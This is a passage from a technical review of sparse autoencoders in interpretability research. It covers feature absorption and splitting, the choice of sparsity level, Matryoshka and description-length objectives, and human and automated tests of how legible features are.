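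Absorption can also be partial. In one simulation, the broad feature's strength varied slightly. Its atom fired alongside the narrower one at 0.22 where the true strength was 1.00, and did not fire where the true strength was 0.75. Absorption was reduced but not eliminated in another simulation, where the narrower feature occurred without the broad one in 5% of its appearances. When both features were present, the broad atom fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

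### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a category with clear right answers, the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B, then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, for the features that best matched each probe. None of the SAEs was as accurate as the probes.

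One SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 atoms and an average of 59 active, has a feature that seems to detect "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it detects, is 0.81. However, it does not fire on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" feature's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but its coefficient is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

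The network uses this contribution. Zeroing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature's atom, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. A reader who saw only the inputs that activate this feature would have no reason to suspect that it carries spelling information.

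Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as a share of the words the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if none of the letter's main features fires on it and one other feature, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the spelling. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with the dictionary's width and sparsity. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where absorption is spread across several features or the main feature fires weakly.

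The measure also stops working after layer 17, because it relies on interventions and the model has by then moved the spelling information to a later word. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the test to later layers by replacing the intervention with a comparison of projections onto the probe's direction. First letters remain a common test case and are used in *Tree SAE* (2026). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, which is useful because spelling is an unusual kind of category and absorption might be more or less common in other kinds.

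Feature splitting, in which narrower features replace a broad one, is often less of a problem. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Both are easy to name, and a researcher who finds both can combine them.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the merged atom is one case of a general rule. Dorrell examines what must be true of any dictionary that small changes cannot improve, without assuming, as the uniqueness theorems do, that a sparse process generated the data. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, with weight λ, on the total size of the coefficients. Atoms have length one and coefficients are never negative.

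For two features d and e that are sometimes both off, the rule requires

1 − cos(d, e) ≤ (largest coefficient of e while d is off) / (average coefficient of e)

and the same with d and e exchanged. The atoms a and b fail. While a is off, b is always zero, so the right-hand side is 0, and the left-hand side is 1 because the atoms are perpendicular. No other angle would help, since the condition holds only if the two atoms are identical.

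The atoms a and m pass. Their cosine is 0.71, so the left-hand side is 0.29. While a is off, m reaches 1.41, which is 20 times its average over all inputs. While m is off, a reaches five times its average.

The full condition covers all features together:

−cos θ_d ∈ convex hull of { z̄ / |min z̄| : z_d = 0 }

The vector cos θ_d lists the cosines between atom d and every atom in the dictionary, and z̄ is the code minus its average, with each entry then divided by the absolute value of its minimum. The vector −cos θ_d must be a weighted average of the values z̄ takes while feature d is off.

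Features pass easily if switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged, as with independent sparse features. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also pass if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of them. If at most half the inputs mention an animal, these categories pass regardless of the angles between their atoms. Correlation alone does not make features fail, provided each sometimes occurs strongly without the other.

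#### Why hierarchies split

A feature for "dog" and a feature for "labrador" break the rule because every labrador is a dog. One way to satisfy the rule is feature splitting, where each breed has an atom and dogs in general have none. This works because the breeds exclude one another. Another way is absorption, where a "dog" atom remains but fires only for dogs whose breed has no atom of its own. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

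A missing "dog" feature is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the category, because the objective excludes strict hierarchies from the best dictionary whether or not the network represents them.

#### Why opposed pairs appear

Suppose a property such as the formality of a text has strengths 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on five equally common inputs. If the SAE's offset is at 0, one atom can reconstruct all five, with coefficients that add up to 6. If the offset is at the median, 1, the inputs lie at −1, −1, 0, 1 and 2 relative to it, and the coefficients add up to only 5. But coefficients can't be negative, so the two inputs below the median need a second atom in the opposite direction.

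With strengths of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is 0 and a single atom is best. Dorrell proves more generally that, for a weak penalty, a one-dimensional property gets one atom if it is active on less than half of the inputs and two opposed atoms if it is active on more. This agrees with earlier observations of SAEs for Gemma 2, where features that fired on 10 to 50% of inputs formed opposed pairs unless the SAE allowed negative coefficients.

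One member of such a pair fires when the property is weaker than usual, and most strongly when it is absent. To interpret this member from its top examples, a person would have to notice that the property is missing from them.

#### What happens as the dictionary grows

If an SAE reconstructs an input from two atoms that point in different directions, the coefficients add up to more than the straight-line distance from the offset to the reconstruction. An extra atom pointing from the offset to the reconstruction would give the same result with a smaller sparsity penalty. With enough atoms, the best dictionary therefore has one atom for each ray, or direction from the offset, that contains data. Inputs closer to the offset than λ need no atom.

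The example with a and b has only two rays, so splitting stops at two atoms. Dorrell also trained a dictionary with 30 atoms on cross-shaped data, and only four ever fired. Activation vectors for text vary far more, so a wide enough dictionary would come close to a list of the training examples. Peng and colleagues' finding that broad features can return in larger dictionaries does not contradict this, because they hold the number of active atoms fixed in their theory, while the penalty here always favours shorter codes.

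#### Why the conditions fail on distant data

Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with English web text. Among the roughly 3,700 features that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million pairs violated the rule. Applied to the same text at other layers, the SAE produced 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. Violations also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia.

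They appear because the rule depends on which features occur together, and this changes with the text. One feature responds to foreign words in English sentences, such as "résumé". On English text, a feature for ordinary grammar fired 2,129 times, and the foreign-word feature was off in 2,115 of those cases. On French Wikipedia, the foreign-word feature fires almost everywhere, so features for ordinary grammar no longer occur without it. This hierarchy did not exist in the training data, so the dictionary was never adapted to it.

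A violation is a warning that an SAE no longer fits the data and that descriptions based on the old data may no longer hold. Passing is weaker evidence that the SAE still fits, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A pair can pass because of a single token on which the narrower feature fires alone. The conditions would therefore miss the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' simulation, where the narrower feature sometimes occurred alone.

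### When the number of active atoms is wrong

Merging can also happen without a hierarchy if an SAE has too few active atoms. Suppose a and b now sometimes occur alone and sometimes together, but each code may contain only one atom. If the SAE uses the atom a for the input a + b, the squared error is 1. Tilting this atom 10° towards b lowers that error to 0.66, while the error on a alone rises from 0 to only 0.03. This tilt lowers the total error unless a occurs alone more than 11 times as often as with b. Even then, a smaller tilt would help, because the error on a + b falls roughly in proportion to the angle, while the error on a alone rises roughly with its square.

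In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study this effect for L0, the average number of active atoms per input. Their first simulation had five features, with two present on average, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started at the correct dictionary but moved away from it during training, and the atoms for those four features each picked up some of the remaining feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, the atoms picked up a negative amount of that direction. In a language model, an atom for "French poetry" might therefore include a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" direction.

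A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE found the true features. At 18, many atoms were correct, but at 5, all of them were mixtures. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as is common practice, would reject the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local optimum when L0 is too low. Correcting L0 later in training may not fix the problem. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and ended at 11 kept many wrong features, although one that started at 20 recovered.

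Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between atoms to find the right L0 for a language model, because mixing in shared features makes atoms more similar. In their simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small sets of features also performed best as classifiers at around that L0, in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

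The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750 some atoms seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The first-letter experiments found the cleanest features at lower values, an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second. Those experiments scored one feature per letter and covered a single kind of category, so the best setting may depend on the concept. A better L0 would not remove absorption, because a merged atom makes the code sparser even when enough atoms are active.

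### Matryoshka SAEs

One response is to change the objective so that broad features are worth keeping. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the first m₁ atoms must reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction at level i as

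x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = D₁…ₘᵢ z₁…ₘᵢ + b

where the subscripts mean that only the first mᵢ atoms and coefficients take part, and b is the offset. Training adds up the errors of all levels.

Suppose the first level in the "short" example contains only the atom a. If a fires on every word with S, the first level's error on "short" is 1. With absorption, a stops firing on "short" and this error rises to 2, although absorption still shortens the full code.

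However, the first level is a very small dictionary, and it has too few atoms, just as an SAE with a low L0 has too few active ones. If we counted only the first level's error and ignored the offset and the sparsity penalty, the best single atom for the 20% of inputs at a and the 5% at a + b would lean about 13° towards b. Dorrell similarly concludes that in any dictionary that contains "dog" but has no room for "labrador", the "dog" atom must take in some of the "labrador" direction.

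*Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this kind of mixing "hedging" and finds that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The two effects push the encoder in opposite directions, so giving the smaller levels less weight can make them partly cancel out. A weight multiplier of about 0.75 outperformed both standard SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including feature splitting.

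*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in the *SAEBench* tests on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. The paper adds that the design does not fully solve the problems of SAEs.

A more recent analysis suggests another cost. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also write about absorption but mean the reverse case, in which the narrower features disappear into the broad one. In their model, each of k active children, such as "apple" and "pear", consists of a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. An atom for each child gives exact reconstruction at a cost of λk, where λ is now the price of one active atom. A single parent atom costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

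λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and two active children, the threshold is 0.5. For a Matryoshka SAE whose first level is fixed to the parent, a heuristic argument gives a threshold of α², or 0.25. Such an SAE would keep "fruit" but stop distinguishing apples from pears at a weaker penalty than a standard SAE would.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the threshold falls. In their experiments on a real model, Pythia-160M, a measure of how much the atoms favour a category over its members followed the predicted order. The partial correlations on held-out categories were −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. These results support the theory of hierarchies, but they did not test the Matryoshka prediction because the experiments used ordinary TopK SAEs.

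### Description length

Another response replaces sparsity with a different measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activation vectors to a friend who already has the dictionary. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, they prefer the one whose codes take the fewest bits to send. A code with L0 active atoms from a dictionary of D atoms takes at most about

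L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each coefficient and log₂ D the number needed to specify which atom it belongs to. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts the same quantity as a measure of how concise an explanation is.

Unlike sparsity, this measure limits the size of the dictionary. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 atoms, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per coefficient, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 neuron values directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so one atom is always enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula yields only about 2,006, since naming the sequence takes 1,999 bits and the coefficient takes 7. They seem to have multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest code, though by a smaller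 margin, and the comparison favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

Their experiment compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Smaller dictionaries gave point-like fragments, and larger ones gave features that resembled whole digits. This match with human intuition is encouraging, but it rests on inspecting the features, not on a test with readers.

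Description length can also determine whether a combination of two features should get its own atom. Suppose features are either on or off, and the sender encodes each one separately. A feature that is on for a share p of inputs then takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per input. This formula gives the following totals for three cases.

| How the two features occur | Bits with separate atoms | Bits if the combination has its own atom |
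|---|---|---|
| Each on 10% of inputs, independent | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Each on 10%, together on 5% | 0.938 | 0.859 |
| Narrower (5%) inside broader (25%) | 1.098 | 1.008 |

Adding the extra atom makes the code sparser in all three cases. When the features are independent, it also makes the description longer, so minimising description length prevents some needless splitting. But in the last case, with "starts with S" and "short", absorption still gives the shorter description.

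To handle hierarchies, Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in trees and sending information about a narrower feature only when the broader one is on. In the last case this takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.2) = 0.992 bits, less than the 1.008 for the merged atom. They argue that people can still understand such features because each tree can be read on its own.

As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out in their 2026 conference paper, the rule compares only SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, so it can't select L0 for a dictionary of a given size, where changing L0 also changes the error. The tree's advantage over absorption also disappears if the sender uses the fact that the atoms a and m never fire together, because the sender can then encode the merged dictionary in 0.992 bits as well. Description length then gives no reason to prefer the dictionary in which "starts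 with S" fires on every word that starts with S.

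## How legibility to people is measured

The "starts with S" feature that absorption stops from firing on "short" is easy to name but hard to predict. Legibility involves at least four abilities, and a person can have one without the others:

- naming what the feature responds to
- agreeing with other people on the name
- predicting where or when the feature fires on new inputs
- predicting how the network's output changes when someone changes the feature

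Raw success rates are hard to interpret, because people can guess. Barez and colleagues therefore define the utility of an explanation as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 70% of the time with an explanation and 55% of the time without it, the explanation's utility is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. The suggested measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which makes a similar correction for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people sort features into "clear" and "unclear", each calls 90% of them clear, and they agree on 90%. If they had made the same proportion of "clear" judgements at random, they would have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

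The fourth ability, predicting how changing a feature will change the model's output, is the most demanding. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, count a feature as interpretable only if it reliably fires on a human concept and changing it changes the same concept in the output. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic set a "transit infrastructure" feature in one of its Claude models to five times its maximum. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model recommended walking before the change and walking across the bridge after it. Someone who knew only the feature's label might have expected the model to recommend taking a bus. None of the human studies below asked participants for this kind of prediction, so they cover the first three abilities at most.

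### Word intrusion in topic models

The problem of measuring legibility is older than SAEs. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. People interpret a topic by looking at its most probable words, but researchers used to judge the models mainly by statistical fit, meaning how much probability a model assigns to documents outside its training data.

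*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested directly whether people could make sense of a topic model's topics. In its word intrusion task, participants see a topic's five most probable words mixed with one word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the list "racket, umpire, flour, serve, court, match", most people will pick out "flour". If the topic has no recognisable theme, they can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. People sometimes found the intruder less often in topics from models with a better statistical fit. Statistical fit therefore could not replace asking people, and neither can reconstruction error for SAEs.

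Participants never had to name the topic. This makes the task quick and easy to score, but a participant can find "flour" just by noticing that it belongs in a kitchen.

### Forced choices about vision units

The same difficulty arose in research on image networks. In a test that Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021, a participant sees images that strongly activate a unit, such as a neuron, and images that barely activate it. The participant then chooses which of two new images also strongly activates the unit, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

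Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied this test to 80 units from each of nine networks and concluded that more capable networks are not necessarily more interpretable. They also published more than 130,000 responses, each with the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. They used these responses to check whether two properties make a unit readable, a clearly localised peak of activation within the image and sparse activation. Neither was meaningfully related to how well people did.

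Participants can score above chance on this test without seeing what strongly activates a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials for ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Both results were significantly above chance. If the weakly activating images all show corn, for instance, a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

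The shortcut affects comparisons between networks because it helps more with one than with the other. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the control scores leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. ResNet-50's higher control score also left it less room for improvement. As a share of that room, the gains are 23/40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The control experiment shows that the raw scores are not comparable, but it doesn't establish which network is easier to read.

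Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the forced choice in 2024. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) replaces the participant with a program that compares the new images with the reference images and chooses the better match, using a measure of how similar two images look to people. According to Colin and colleagues, MIS correlates with human results, and the differences it finds between networks come mainly from a minority of extremely unreadable units. MIS makes testing far cheaper, but the program can presumably use the same shortcut because it performs the same task.

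### Pointing and describing

In their main study, Colin and colleagues removed the wrong answer that participants could rule out. They tested two supervised vision transformers (ViT-S and ViT-B), which learn from labelled images, and four foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP), which learn from much broader data or without labels. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of each model, then selected the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each of 559 photographs. Each model's scores therefore also depend on its SAE.

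Participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, along with heatmaps of where it fires in the photographs. They then did one of two tasks. In the localizability task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Of about 440 people recruited online, 377 passed the quality checks, and the analysis uses about 13,400 of their responses.

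A click's score depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. If p is the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and p_μ the same share for the average value, the score is

s = 0.5·p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and otherwise s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

Suppose the average lies at the 70th percentile (p_μ = 0.70). A click at the 94th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.9. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5·p_μ, or 0.40 in this example.

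Semanticity is measured by two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with the CLIP model, between a participant's description of a feature and the nine photographs, cropped around the place where the feature fires most strongly. Unrelated descriptions and images score about 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that compares sentences. For each model, the table gives the median localizability (multiplied by 100), median plausibility, median agreement and average confidence.

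| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on the first three measures. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they were worst at predicting where those features fire (localizability) and gave the least similar descriptions of them (agreement). Asking people whether a feature makes sense to them is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

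The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the heatmaps, which are estimates of where a feature fires. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. Its lead in plausibility was less affected. Supervised models also came first when six other models replaced CLIP as the judge.

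Across the six models, localizability correlated strongly with plausibility (0.84) and agreement (0.82). Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that both tasks measure one stable property, so either task may be enough. Using one task is reasonable for ranking models, but a single feature can score well on one task and badly on the other, as some of their examples do. The study also can't rate individual features precisely, because it tested many features with few trials each. The researchers chose this design after a pilot showed that testing more features improves the estimate of a model's score more than repeating the test on the same ones.

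Colin and colleagues also conclude that legibility is unrelated to capability. I think six models are too few to support this, because a rank correlation across six models has to exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The three legibility measures all correlated negatively with accuracy at classifying images and at dividing them into labelled regions, with rank correlations from −0.48 to −0.77. These results are compatible with no relation and also with a considerable trade-off.

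The significant correlations rest on the same small sample. Models whose features fire in small areas of an image scored higher on localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). Zimmermann and colleagues found that a localised peak does not make a unit easier to read, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared individual units, and a difference between whole models could have another cause that happens to accompany small areas, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge. Models also scored higher when the similarity they assigned to broad categories more closely matched people's judgements, although this was significant in only one of two datasets. Matching people's judgements of similarity within a category, such as between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference.

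### Automated interpretation for language models

SAEs for language models can have millions of features, far too many for human participants. Researchers therefore use a language model both to describe the features and to test the descriptions. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network and its SAE on a large collection of text, and save passages on which the feature fires.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, with the feature's activity marked, and ask for a short description.
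3. Give a language model the description and other passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activity.
4. Score the predictions, and average the scores over many features to rate the SAE.

Step 3 has several versions. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one called simulation in 2023. The model predicts a value for every token, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Suppose a feature's values on the words "The tennis match ended early" are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 0. A model given the description "tennis" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.97. If a vaguer description leads it to predict 10 for "early" as well, the correlation falls to 0.53.

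Simulation is expensive because the model must make a prediction for every token. In detection, the model only decides which passages contain a token on which the feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost of detection at about 1/150 that of simulation, partly because detection can use open models. In a third version, fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. All three use a language model in place of the person to test the third ability, predicting when a feature fires.

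#### Clues in the test items

A high score is evidence for a description only if the model needed the description to achieve that score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Passages on which a feature fires are cut to 17 tokens around its strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked in these passages and almost never in the others. Without using the description, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, while the language models that read the descriptions averaged 83.8%.

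The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the passages without activity were instead placed at random, the rule's score would fall to 88.0%. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks, not their positions, reached 96.9%.

This doesn't show that the language models used the clue. They rarely followed it when it pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such items for each model. But a score of 84% means little when a rule can pass the test without the description. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score and repeating the test with descriptions swapped between features. On passages cut at random places, a commercial model reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with swapped ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 and 0.019. The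 descriptions clearly contained information, but the predictions were far from accurate.

#### Randomly initialised networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. These were either the weights from before training or random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Fuzzing scores were similar for the random and trained networks in many settings, especially for the larger models.

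A further control gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so a word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores dropped nearly to chance. This suggests that a random network can produce legible features as long as it preserves the identity of the words.

To compare features from trained and random networks, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activity is spread over tokens. If pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i, the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks but not in random ones. It was generally lower in the random networks, so many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

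A feature for one word is legible, and its high score is correct, but the score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that a new way of reading a network's weights raised interpretability scores even for randomly generated matrices, so most of the apparent improvement was not real. Heap and colleagues recommend using a random network as a routine baseline.

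#### Texts that a feature misses

The usual tests are also poor at finding texts that fit a feature's description but don't make it fire. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions tennis, and a feature labelled "tennis" fires on 40% of those. If a test includes 100 random texts on which the feature doesn't fire, on average 0.06 of them will mention tennis. The label will almost always get a high score, although it is wrong about 60% of the texts that mention tennis.

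Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such misses by showing a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires and asking it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't lower the measured sensitivity.

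In an SAE with about a million atoms, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had automated interpretation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity.

The result depends on the new passages resembling the originals. In a blind check of 102 passages, human judges called 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, and said the same of 83% of the real examples. The main limitation is that Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when their own examples were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. They note that this may favour simpler features.

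Descriptions can also miss inputs that a feature does fire on. Ronge and colleagues examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found unusual activation patterns, as well as features on similar themes that were hard to tell apart. Their title refers to a "coffee" feature that fires on coffins, although the two words share little except their first four letters. A description based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can miss such cases. Ronge and colleagues cite a suggestion by Anthropic researchers to treat automated descriptions as hypotheses about what features represent.

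### Human and automated judgements compared

An automated score that replaces human readers should be high for features people can read and low for features they can't. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested an automated score for image SAEs against human participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into 16 patches and had one model write a caption for each patch. A language model used the captions and the feature's activity to write a description of the feature, then predicted its activity on new images from their captions.

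Human participants did the same two tasks, but they saw the images themselves and used a simpler three-value scale. Of 21 people, 16 gave usable answers. They saw only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, and took 25 minutes on average. Most named both concepts correctly but found predicting the activity much harder. The language model scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, compared with human averages of 0.51 and 0.63.

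Across 14 images, the participants' scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), an estimate that Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge is imprecise. Images on which people predicted badly tended to be difficult for the language model too, but this doesn't show whether the score separates readable from unreadable features. Testing that would require many more features than the two studied, including some that people can't read.

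They also compared the caption-based score with another automated measure, the Monosemanticity Score, which rates a feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, without using any description. The two scores were not strongly correlated across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. At all four layers tested in one model, SAE features were more interpretable than the model's own neurons according to the caption-based score, but less interpretable according to the Monosemanticity Score.

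*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that both the researchers and a separate group of 16 people from outside the field rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer. The researchers rated a random mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable and added a brief explanation. Because these ratings didn't test whether people could make correct predictions, they could reflect the same overconfidence that Colin and colleagues found with DINOv2.

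Other automated measures still need to be compared with human perception. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, introduces measures of how clear a feature's theme is and whether the feature has several meanings, and compares them with human perception in user studies.

### The reader's expertise

Naming depends most on what a reader already knows. In the 2025 study of neurons and features, the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects, among others. Someone who draws in perspective might name the vanishing-point feature at once. Agreement depends on whether the readers have similar backgrounds. If an anatomist writes "mandible" and everyone else writes "jaw", a measure based on wording may count this as partial disagreement, even though they have understood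 the same thing.

When asked to point, a participant can click on the right place without knowing what it is called, but may need training to see the pattern, for example in an X-ray. Colin and colleagues recruited native English speakers online and showed them ordinary photographs, so their results may not apply to radiologists and medical images. They also excluded people who failed too many practice trials, so those who remained were better at the task than the public.

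Predicting the effect of a change probably requires some knowledge of the network as well as the concept. Debugging utility, another measure from Barez and colleagues, is the increase in the share of errors people can fix when they have an explanation. It probably depends on knowledge of the network too, because a person who doesn't know how to repair a model will get little from even an excellent explanation.

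Automated interpretation uses a language model in place of a human reader. The model may be better at chemistry and law than most people, so it can give a high score to a feature that only a specialist would understand. But it can also do worse than a person. In the experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues, the model had only captions to work from, so it missed anything they left out.

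## Whether identifiable features are more legible

Researchers want to conclude that the network represents whatever a readable feature's label names, and they want to know whether people will be able to read a reproducible feature. Inferring either property from the other assumes that identifiability and legibility go together. So far, the arguments about whether they do are better developed than the evidence.

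### What a label can support

A researcher who labels a feature "positive reviews" may be claiming only that it fires on positive reviews, which can be tested on new texts, or also that the network represents positive sentiment separately from everything else. Suppose another dictionary reconstructs the same activation vectors just as accurately, with codes just as sparse, but its features mix sentiment with topic. The label still describes the original feature correctly, but it no longer supports the claim about the network, because the researcher could just as easily have found the other dictionary.

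Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that readable SAE features are not necessarily unique or identifiable. In their account, several explanations usually fit a researcher's evidence equally well, and together they form an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for every explanation in the class. The evidence can therefore justify concluding that a layer contains information about sentiment, but not that sentiment has its own direction.

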